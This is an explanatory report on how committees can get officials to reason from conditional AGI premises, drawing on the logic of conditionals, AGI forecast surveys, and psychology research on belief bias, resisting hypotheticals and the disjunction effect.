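# Getting decision makers to reason seriously about conditional AI scenarios

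## What a conditional question about AI asks

A conditional AI scenario describes a possible future in which AI has reached some stated level, and people reason from it without first agreeing that it will happen. Governments, armed forces and companies use such scenarios to plan for developments whose timing their own staff dispute. The scenarios usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The "if" part of a scenario is its premise, and the planning question is what the institution should do if the premise comes true.

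Discussions of conditional questions about AI often stall early. For example, a parliamentary committee might ask a senior labour ministry official what the ministry would do if AGI arrived by 2030, and the official might reply that AGI won't arrive by then. That forecast may well be correct, but it doesn't tell the committee what the ministry would do if AGI did arrive.

### Judging, supposing, working out

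A full answer requires judging how likely AGI by 2030 is, supposing that it has happened, and working out what follows for the ministry. The official stopped after the first step, but a low probability doesn't show what the plan should contain. Someone who puts AGI by 2030 at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can write the same list of offices that would be unable to cope and laws that would need changing.

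The philosopher Frank Ramsey described how supposing works in a widely cited footnote, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. Ramsey wrote that two people who argue over "if p, then q?" while doubting p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q from there. They are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, and if p turns out false, those degrees of belief are void rather than wrong. In the late 1960s Robert Stalnaker extended the procedure to premises that a person already rejects. In the resulting procedure, called the Ramsey test, a person adds the premise to their beliefs, adjusts their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and checks whether the consequence holds.

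The labour ministry official has to set aside the belief that AI will stall before 2030, along with the ministry's employment projections for the following decade. The official can keep most other beliefs. The benefits software is just as old, the number of caseworkers is the same, and a large procurement still takes, say, three years. These facts are most of what the official needs to say quite a lot about which office would fail first if unemployment claims suddenly doubled.

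The arithmetic shows why a sceptic can do this without inconsistency. Write A for "AGI arrives by 2030" and B for "the benefits system fails". Belief in B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

An official might think there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives (A), and a 4.5% chance that AGI arrives and the system fails (A and B). On Ramsey's reading of "if", the official should then be 90% sure that the system fails if AGI arrives, and 10% sure that it copes. Elementary logic instead treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. On that reading, the official should be 99.5% sure that the system fails if AGI arrives, and also 95.5% sure that it copes, simply because AGI probably won't arrive. Every plan then looks about equally good, so these figures don't help the official choose between them.

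"If A, then do B" works in much the same way. To choose between two responses to AGI, the ministry compares how each would turn out in a world where AGI exists, so the probability of that world doesn't affect the choice. The official's doubts do matter to the budget when the ministry has to pay for something before anyone knows whether A is true. For a planner who simply weighs expected costs, a step that costs c today and would save b if AGI arrives is worth taking when P(A) × b is greater than c. For example, spending €10 million to avert a €1 billion failure is worthwhile at any probability above 1%.

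Ramsey allowed one exception in the same footnote. Someone certain that p is false can no longer make sense of the question unless it is taken as asking what some law or hypothesis implies. (In the formula, P(A) is zero and the division fails.) An official who is certain that claims won't double might therefore be honestly puzzled by the question. But the official can still consider what would follow from the ministry's laws and staffing if claims doubled, which is most of what the committee wanted to know.

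None of this calls for unusual talent. People master "if" at an early age, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) points out, and forecasters already answer conditional questions about AI in numbers. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts made several forecasts under two premises. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. For 2031 the median expert expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. (The difference isn't purely the effect of better AI, since a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too.)

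### What would count as AGI

A conditional question is easier to reason about when its premise is definite, but "AGI by 2030" can mean several things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. This report uses the definition of AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Other definitions require AI that can pursue complex goals without a human choosing the methods, that automates nearly all AI research, or that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

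They also separate three stages that people often treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses put it into ordinary products and workflows. Finally, the economy or the balance of power measurably changes. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Which stage matters most depends on the institution. A cybersecurity agency has to worry once a dangerous capability exists anywhere, whereas a labour ministry can watch the labour market and still have some time to respond. The committee would have got a better answer if it had named the stage it meant.

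### How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

People who agree on the definition still disagree about capability, mainly about whether today's kind of model will meet it with more computing power and data. Those who think so point to scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as both increase and have held over several orders of magnitude. Doubters such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun hold that language models lack a working model of the world and cannot plan, so someone will have to invent a different design.

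Test scores don't settle whether a model is AGI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. It scored 99.9% when run with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives both figures, along with the test maker's warning that even a saturated score would not prove AGI. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

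How quickly AI would be adopted is a separate disagreement. The best-known sceptics of rapid adoption are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues place them among those who doubt that even AGI-level capability would quickly transform the economy. Adoption can be slow because regulators take time, firms have to reorganise, robots and factories have to be built, and workers and voters may resist. The standard precedent is electricity, which American factories began adopting two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing.

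Their opponents answer that software spreads far faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and that a sufficiently capable system could help firms install it. User counts are weak evidence about deep changes in how firms work. The RAND review's evidence for slow integration is also weak, because it is old. It consists of Danish labour-market data that stop in early 2024 and a trial of early-2025 coding tools in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower while believing they were faster.

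The "normal technology" view is a claim about what follows from the premise, so someone can hold it and still accept the premise. An official who holds it could have given the committee a perfectly good answer by granting AGI by 2030, saying that mass unemployment would still be many years off, and planning for a slow change in which some occupations go first.

### The spread of estimates

Estimates in circulation in late 2026 run from "already here" to the next century, and many of them refer to different things.

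The headline expert estimate in the RAND review is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. It comes from a survey of AI researchers taken in 2023, long before the current generation of models. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defines the term as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. (Two chapters of the RAND review define it much more weakly, in terms of most professions and a typical human.) The same survey put "full automation of labor" at 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the extra time for deployment in one place and to wording in another. Wording seems the better explanation, since the survey's definition covers machines that someone could build, whether or not anyone uses them.

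The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer survey, but not a repeat of the earlier one. Its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders answered in April and May 2026. For the scenario to count as having happened, most of the panel would have to agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The 2050 date is therefore a conditional estimate. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

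Other groups expect AGI sooner. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners, most of them current or former government staff. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* includes the running estimate from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* covers an interview in which Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave his personal estimate.

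| Who, and when | What has to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | AI better and cheaper than humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
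| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), same survey | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | Four conditions, a lower bar than many definitions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| US national security practitioners, April–July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expect it by 2035 |
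| Legg, in The Decoder | "Minimal" AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread. Legg's is among the easiest to meet, and Legg expects "full" AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. The choice of respondents also matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents to the security survey through professional networks, and they warn that people who already care about AI may be overrepresented. Some respondents rejected AGI altogether as a basis for policy. One argued that work on national security capabilities can go ahead without judging whether AGI is likely.

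Some people say the premise has already come true. On 8 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same model, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men have products to sell. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society observed, and no generally accepted test exists.

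Experts' recent forecasting record is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. The evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed ten months later that an internal model had produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and checked it. That doesn't refute a 60% forecast, and a proof about fluids is little evidence about most jobs. But these experts have underestimated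 the pace of progress on questions that have already been resolved, so it would be odd to assume that their 2050 date leaves plenty of time.

### Waiting for agreement is a decision

If the official accepts all of this but waits for the experts to agree, agreement may not come in time. Sarma and colleagues think the adoption question could stay open until people see what happens when far more capable systems meet real barriers. Judging by September 2026, the argument might continue even after such systems arrive. There may also be no reliable warning. In the security survey, 39% of practitioners were confident that reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, and 39% were sceptical.

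The ministry's procurement takes three years, so if it waits until 2028 for a consensus, it is choosing to still be using the old software in 2030. That could be the right choice. Early action takes money from present problems, and hasty rules can protect large firms and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a flight that 30% of experts say will explode, where nobody would conclude that the lack of consensus means there is nothing to do. The comparison understates the cost of early action, because skipping a flight costs far less than rebuilding a benefits system, but it correctly treats carrying on as planned as a choice.

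People who disagree about dates can still work from one premise. Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, that its writers' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The writers still set the scenario around roughly the year they thought most likely. Defence planners likewise prepare for a war over Taiwan without having to agree on when it might start, and Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI the same way, with agreed triggers for revisiting the plans. The labour ministry's official could have told the committee that AGI by 2030 is unlikely, but that the claims system would fail within months if it came. The official could also have said that a replacement takes three years, and whether the ministry wants to pay for one now.

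## Why people reject or rewrite a hypothetical premise

The labour ministry's official knew how old the benefits software was and how long a procurement takes, which was enough to answer the committee, but disputed the date instead. Psychologists have observed similar responses since the 1930s in villagers, children, students and paid survey participants, and have found several causes. The cause matters to whoever asks the question, because someone who has never seen anything like the premise needs a different kind of help from someone who can see what the question is leading to and doesn't like it.

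### Premises outside people's experience

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes an expedition to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, when collective farms and schools were spreading through a region where most peasants couldn't read. Luria's team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and posed logic problems as riddles during the conversation. In one riddle, they told listeners that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is there, then asked what colour its bears are.

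A 37-year-old villager answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the team repeated the riddle, the villager mentioned having seen a black bear and added, "We always speak only of what we see." The villager said an old man who had seen a white bear could be believed, but the villager hadn't seen one and so couldn't say. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the words, the bears must be white.

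The villager's rule is a good one for judging testimony. The villager took the premise as a stranger's report about bears and wanted to know who had been there to look. Luria thought that such villagers mistrusted any premise that didn't come from their own experience, and that they took "all bears" to mean some particular bears, so they didn't connect the riddle's sentences. They reasoned well about matters that concerned them directly. When the team asked whether cotton, which needs heat and dry weather, could grow in cold, damp England, people in the most isolated villages often said that they had never been there. After a long discussion and being asked to go by the words alone, some reluctantly agreed that it couldn't.

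Luria gives dialogues but no counts. Cole and Scribner (1974) give figures for the Kpelle people of Liberia in *Culture and Thought*. Adults who lived traditionally solved 33% of such problems, mostly for the wrong reasons, while young adults in high school solved 90%. Unschooled children aged 10 to 14 answered like the traditional adults, and children who had reached third grade answered more like the high-school students. Cole and Scribner found no sign of a separate "primitive" logic. The Kpelle made the same kinds of mistake as American college students, but they also showed "a refusal to remain within the boundaries of the problem".

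Sylvia Scribner later called this tendency to answer from experience an "empirical bias" and proposed that schooling moves people towards a more "theoretical" approach. Burnett and Medin (2008) point out in *Reasoning Across Cultures* that Luria's groups also differed in their work, social relations and outlook, so the interviews can't isolate the cause.

Whatever the cause, changing how the question is asked can help people reason from the premise. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, tested illiterate adults who had never been to school and adults with limited schooling. Some premises concerned something unknown, and others contradicted everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on what they already knew. When told to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from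 the premises. Burnett and Medin note that a gap between the schooled and the unschooled remained, so the distant-planet framing did not fully substitute for schooling.

The idea of presenting a premise as make-believe came from work with young children. In four experiments, Dias found that children reasoned better from premises contrary to their experience when the problem was part of a make-believe game, and that the improvement came from the make-believe rather than the toys on the table. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) reports that, among five-year-olds in England and Brazil, a fantasy framing eliminated the difference between those who had been to school and those who hadn't.

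Setting a premise on a distant planet probably works because listeners have no experience to check it against, and the speaker plainly isn't asking them to believe it. The labour ministry's official went to school and would solve the bear riddle immediately. But an official who says "I've never seen an AI do a caseworker's job, so I can't tell you what would happen" is refusing to reason from the premise for the same reason the villager did, which is that he hasn't seen it himself.

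### Premises that people already disbelieve

Sometimes what people already know interferes with their reasoning from a premise. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In the standard demonstration, from 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that no nutritional things are inexpensive, some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, and therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The argument is logically valid, but most people think its conclusion is false.

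| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Later experiments have found the same pattern many times. The students did respond to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they rejected almost half of the valid arguments that had unbelievable conclusions. An argument that AGI would lead to the collapse of the benefits system might be valid and still look wrong to an official who can't believe that the system would collapse.

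People can often reason well from premises they know to be false. *A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that instructions to think logically let people suppress what they know about the real world. The hypothesis predicts that people find this easier with clearly false premises than with fairly believable ones. If so, "AGI by 2030" is a difficult premise for sceptics, who don't accept it but find it too plausible to treat as fiction, and so keep checking whether it is true. The hypothesis would also help explain why people reason better from premises about a distant planet than from premises about Novaya Zemlya.

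Premises can also contain value judgements, which people resist in a different way. In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart gave 845 participants in the United States short scenarios that each contained an odd claim. In one, the only surviving painting by Picasso's greatest student is a canvas covered edge to edge in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, and the odd claim is that it is beautiful. Other scenarios contained odd factual claims instead of odd judgements. Participants rated how weird the claim was, how hard it was to imagine, and whether they would accept it as true within a work of fiction.

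A claim's weirdness accounted for 27% of the variation in how hard people found it to imagine, and whether it was a fact or a judgement added only about two percentage points. Weirdness accounted for 6% of the variation in whether people accepted the claim as true in the story, and the kind of claim accounted for a further 13%. Participants could imagine the odd judgements about as easily as the odd facts, but they were less willing to accept the judgements on the author's word. The writer of an AI scenario can therefore expect less resistance to stipulating that AI does most office work than to stipulating that the result is fair or disastrous, and can leave that judgement to the official.

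### Premises that people quietly change

Some people answer a slightly different question without noticing, rather than disputing the premise. Luria had seen villagers garble the riddles when they repeated them, so Scribner made repetition part of the test. Participants answered a problem and then recalled it. The experimenter slowly read it out again, and they recalled it a second time. The second attempt was often no better than the first.

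One of these problems was about a chief's brother who had given either a goat or a chicken, and had not given a goat. Had he given a chicken? A participant said yes, "I know he gave it to him", and then retold the problem twice without ever mentioning that the brother had not given a goat. The answer was correct, so a researcher who scored only answers would have counted it as a success. (Cole and Scribner warn that what people recall may not be exactly the problem they tried to solve.)

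University-educated people do something similar. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many readers call it wrong and then run out of reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman tested whether readers believed the story. Across three studies, participants tended not to believe the act was harmless. Once the researchers took account of what participants believed and valued, almost nobody was dumbfounded.

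Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it isn't the same as having relied on it. Few of their own participants mentioned harm unprompted, endorsed it as a reason and applied it consistently, and McHugh's team again found some who were dumbfounded. This is a good objection to the claim that disbelief explains the moral verdict, but it doesn't show that readers accepted the stipulation.

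Trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one, provide more direct evidence. In seven studies with 968 people, published in 2018 as *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues told participants explicitly what each action would lead to. Participants replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, which influenced their moral judgements. For example, a reader told that a falling man will certainly stop the trolley may still suspect that it will roll on.

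An official can rewrite a premise about AI without appearing to resist it. The official might say, "Fine, suppose AGI arrives," and then plan for a better chatbot. A committee would only notice the change by asking the official to describe the supposed world before saying what the ministry would do in it.

### Premises whose consequences people dislike

People also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, participants read a scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% agreed. The same pattern appeared among supporters of gun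 control, who played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

An official who expects the question "what if AGI arrives by 2030?" to lead to a demand for a huge retraining budget has a motive to dispute the date. A committee could weaken that motive by asking what would fail in that scenario before anyone mentions a remedy.

People may reject a hypothetical premise when every available answer is unpleasant. Cole and Scribner describe a study in which John Gay told a folk tale about two suitors who threaten to kill a father unless he accepts one of them. Each suitor offers gifts joined by "and" or "or", such as "money and sickness" or "money or sickness", and the listener has to work out which offer is better. The Kpelle participants made no more mistakes than 36 American college students. But about a fifth of the Kpelle answers avoided the choice,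 for example by saying that the listener would rather die than accept either man, and nearly all of those came when both offers were bad. The Americans picked the lesser evil. Kpelle high-school students avoided the choice about as often as Kpelle adults who couldn't read, so schooling doesn't seem to have reduced this kind of refusal. Cole and Scribner interpret the refusals as a preference for the more socially appropriate answer, and a minister who won't say which benefit to cut first might have the same preference.

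All of this could suggest that a hypothetical is a hard thing to get people to accept. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, found that it can be easier to accept than the truth. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine subjects, including climate change, policing and taxes on the richest 1%, with each participant seeing five. On each subject participants first guessed a figure, such as how many of the last 20 years NASA counts among the hottest on record. The survey then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

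- The control group simply gave their opinions, for example on whether governments should act strongly against climate change.
- The information group learned the true figure (19 years, in the NASA example) and then gave their opinions.
- The hypothetical group said what their opinions would be if they learned that the figure was 19, without hearing whether it was.

Participants in the hypothetical group, who said what they would think if the fact were true, reported opinions clearly different from the control group's. But among participants in the information group, who were given the fact, opinions were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap between the hypothetical and information groups was widest when the fact was unwelcome to the participant's political side, which is the main reason to suspect motivated reasoning rather than ordinary caution.

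Part of the gap may have another explanation. The hypothetical group considered three different figures in turn, which draws attention to the figure and perhaps invites a different answer each time, while the information group saw only one. This could make people seem more open-minded when supposing than they really are, though it wouldn't easily explain why unwelcome facts widened the gap.

Lilley and Wheaton also gave the hypothetical group the true figure at the end and asked for their actual opinions. On the question they had already answered hypothetically, participants mostly gave the answer they had said they would. On a closely related question they hadn't answered before, they showed almost as much motivated reasoning as the information group. A week later some of the effect had worn off, even on the first question. So an official who has said in advance what the ministry would do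 if claims doubled may be more likely to stick to it when claims do double, at least for a while. But the official would need to have said it about that exact decision, because a general admission that "we would have to respond" probably wouldn't carry over to particular decisions.

How strongly people resist unwelcome information depends on the setting. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports an experiment in which both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans, as long as nothing had stirred up their feelings. When the researchers made partisans feel adversarial, they dismissed more of the unwelcome information, and the two sides ended up further apart after considering the same material. These results fit poorly with Lilley and Wheaton's picture of people who hardly respond to facts. They also suggest that a televised committee hearing is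 one of the worse places to ask an official to suppose something unwelcome.

### The argument over "fighting the hypothetical"

People who enjoy thought experiments have long complained about those who won't accept a premise, which they call "fighting the hypothetical". *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, a post by TimS on the forum LessWrong, argues against this with a legal example. Bob burns down a house with Charlie inside, killing him. Bob had thrown salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that this protects everyone in a burning building. The question is whether Bob killed Charlie "knowingly", as the American Model Penal Code defines the word.

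The answer is no, because the code requires Bob to have been aware that Charlie's death was practically certain. Many people object that no jury would believe Bob. They are right about juries, but the example is meant to distinguish two states of mind, and the objection is about how lawyers prove them. TimS says that people who respond to a trolley problem by calling the police have likewise changed the subject. TimS later clarified that this is sometimes fine, and that the request was only that people notice and justify the change.

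The replies to the post defend people who fight the hypothetical. Several commenters say that hypotheticals are often traps, in which one side extracts an admission to use against the other. Others say that a hypothetical's definitions can assume the disputed claim, so anyone who accepts the terms has already lost the argument. TimS largely agrees, and thinks it is better to point out that a question is loaded than to dodge it.

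Another reply is that moral thought experiments use people's intuitions as evidence about what is right, but those intuitions come from ordinary life and are least reliable in extreme cases. One commenter had taken a quiz that asked whether to stab a firefighter and use the body as a cushion for five children, given a guarantee that this would work. Refusing to believe the guarantee is a sensible habit, because people who feel that certain about such a plan are usually wrong.

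That is a strong objection to drawing moral lessons from bizarre cases. It has less force against the committee's question, which is about how many claims an office can process. The official can answer that from knowledge rather than intuition, and the knowledge is as good in the scenario as outside it. The objection applies again when officials have to predict how voters would behave after two years of mass unemployment, because nobody has experience of that.

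Officials have good reason to fear that a hypothetical question is a trap. If an official tells a committee that the ministry would suspend benefit checks in an emergency, a newspaper can report that the ministry is planning to suspend them. When one commenter met resistance to a hypothetical, they would say that the other person evidently didn't trust their motive for asking, and offer to return to the subject later. The commenter said this worked poorly. It worked better to avoid putting hypotheticals to people who already distrusted the questioner.

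### When refusing is reasonable

Suppose a committee asks a ministry official, "If AGI arrives in 2030 and only a licensing system can prevent a catastrophe, would you support licensing?" The official should refuse to answer, because the premise already assumes that nothing but licensing would work. The committee could instead ask what the ministry would want to control if AGI arrived in 2030. Anyone who proposed licensing would then have to justify it.

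An official can also fairly decline a premise that is too vague to reason from, though asking what it means is better. No one can answer "What would you do about superintelligence?" without knowing what the system can do and who has it. An official can also reasonably ask for a private setting before answering if there are good grounds to think that others will present the answer as a forecast or a promise.

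Low probability is a weaker excuse for rejecting a premise, but it can be a legitimate one, because a ministry doesn't have time to examine every unlikely event. Someone who makes this argument should be able to name more likely or more damaging scenarios that deserve the time instead. Saying "It won't happen" doesn't do that, and it would be hard to defend for a scenario that a fair number of experts consider likely within a few years.

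In all these situations, the official can follow TimS's advice and say openly that the question is the problem. If the official disputes the date instead, the committee is left thinking it has an answer.

### Putting the question to an official

A committee that took the experiments seriously might ask, "Imagine a country with your ministry's staff, software and laws. In January 2030, AI starts doing most office work there, and by June unemployment claims have doubled. Which of its offices fails first, and when would it have had to start fixing the problem?"

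The imaginary country stands in for the distant planet. The question contains no remedy or verdict, and it covers matters that the official knows. Before answering, the official could describe the country's situation back to the committee, which would reveal whether they had quietly changed the premise. A clerk could then record a separate answer for each decision, since Lilley and Wheaton found that commitments on one question barely carried over to the next. The drawback of an invented country is that officials may reason well about it and then decide that it has nothing to do with them, so someone eventually has to put the ministry's own name back into the question.

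None of the experiments tested this whole question, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The evidence that make-believe helps people reason from a premise comes from children and from adults with little or no schooling, who had the most room to improve. Officials already know how to reason this way, so the benefit for them may be small, and may come mostly from making the question feel less like a demand for a forecast.

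The results on unwelcome conclusions probably carry over better to officials. Lilley and Wheaton used a nationally representative panel, whose members had no special difficulty with reading or logic. Survey participants answer anonymously and lose nothing by being open-minded, but an official may have to defend the answer to a minister and so has stronger reasons for caution. Organisations also have taboos about which outcomes staff may discuss. Expertise could help or hurt, because someone who knows the benefits system well can see more of a premise's consequences but can also think of more objections to it.

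### What people do with a forecast

The experiment closest to the committee's subject tested whether people take automation more seriously when they hear that it is close, but it did not settle the question. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang report their survey of 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date.

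UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey ran in March 2024, when the earliest date was about two years away. In the texts, experts predicted that machines could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how confident and worried they were, and rated policies such as limits on automation and more money for AI research.

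Forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs to technology, or more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts did raise concern about job loss, but they didn't change policy preferences. Of the three, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased that concern on its own. Menon and Zhang suspect people found it more credible than the forecasts with closer dates.

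The experiment tested whether people believe a forecast and change their views because of it, so its results don't show that the public can't be moved to think about AGI. Participants were free to dismiss the date, and the survey asked what they expected and supported in the real world. Someone who thought 2026 was absurd could leave every answer unchanged without contradicting themselves. Someone else might have believed the date but already had a settled opinion about basic income.

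To test supposition, researchers would need another group, whom they would ask to set aside whether the forecast is right, imagine that AI has replaced most of those workers by 2030, and say what the government should do then. Lilley and Wheaton's design already includes such a group, and researchers could use Menon and Zhang's three dates in that design with few changes.

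## Why reasoning fails even when the premise is accepted

An official who accepts that AGI may arrive in 2028, in 2035 or never may still put off every decision until the date becomes clearer, including decisions that would be the same whatever the date. Psychologists and economists have studied this failure using choices about holidays, bets and company takeovers. Many participants could work out what to do in each possible situation, but didn't do so while they didn't know which one they were in.

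### The holiday and the exam

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a five-day holiday in Hawaii at a very low price. One group read that they had passed. Another read that they had failed and would have to retake the exam after Christmas. A third group wouldn't learn the result until the day after the offer expired. Everyone could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for an extra day, by which time the third group would know. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-Based Choice*, give the shares:

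| What the student knew | Bought the holiday | Turned it down | Paid $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result unknown | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but fewer than a third of those who didn't know bought it. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect. They thought that students who had passed wanted a reward and students who had failed wanted consolation, while students who didn't know had no definite reason to go. When the researchers asked 123 other people what they would do in each case, two thirds made the same choice both times. So the result would have changed the decision for only about a third of people, yet 61% of the students who didn't know their result were willing to pay to wait for it.

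People who paid for a result that wouldn't affect their choice broke a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. It says that someone who would take an action whether or not an event has happened should take it even if they don't know whether it has happened.

A labour ministry could make the same mistake with its benefits software. If AGI arrives, the ministry needs a new system because claims will rise sharply. If AGI never arrives, it may still need one because the old system is so expensive to maintain. An official who doesn't know which will happen has no single reason to write on the funding request, and may ask for another study of AI timelines instead.

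A second experiment supports the idea that people want a single reason. Tversky and Shafir offered 98 students an imaginary bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, just after they had played an identical one. Of these, 69% accepted when told they had won the first bet and 59% when told they had lost it, but only 36% when they didn't know the result. The researchers then changed the first bet so that it paid either $300 or $600. Now the students would be ahead whatever happened, so they had the same reason to play in both cases. Acceptance was 69% after winning $300, 75% after winning $600 and 73% when the amount was unknown, so uncertainty on its own didn't put people off.

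### How well the effect has held up

The holiday result has held up better than the bet result. A 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues repeated both experiments online with 890 people, and FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as "mixed" in its entry on *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. The holiday effect was somewhat larger than in the original (0.30 against 0.22 on Cramer's V, a scale from 0 to 1). The bet effect fell from 0.26 to 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

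Others have also had trouble replicating the result of the bet. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, describe an Austrian team that found no significant effect with the original stakes, lower stakes or real money. In the original study, 27% of students accepted the second bet after a win and after a loss but refused it when they didn't know the result of the first. Between 5% and 16% did so in the later studies that Broekaert and colleagues compare, including their own. Their main experiment, with 1,119 people, produced the effect only among the more cautious participants, and only when the questions with known results came first. When the question with the unknown result came first, similarly cautious participants became more willing to bet without knowing.

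Researchers have also read too much into the percentages. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, imagine a population in which half would bet only if they knew they had won and half only if they knew they had lost. Nobody bets without knowing, so the shares are 50%, 50% and 0%, yet every individual is consistent. The shares must be further apart than that to show that someone is inconsistent. If 54% would buy the holiday after passing and 57% after failing, at least 11% would buy it either way, and those people should buy it without knowing. The actual share was 32%, so the table alone doesn't prove that any student broke the sure-thing principle. The group of 123 who answered for both results provides better evidence.

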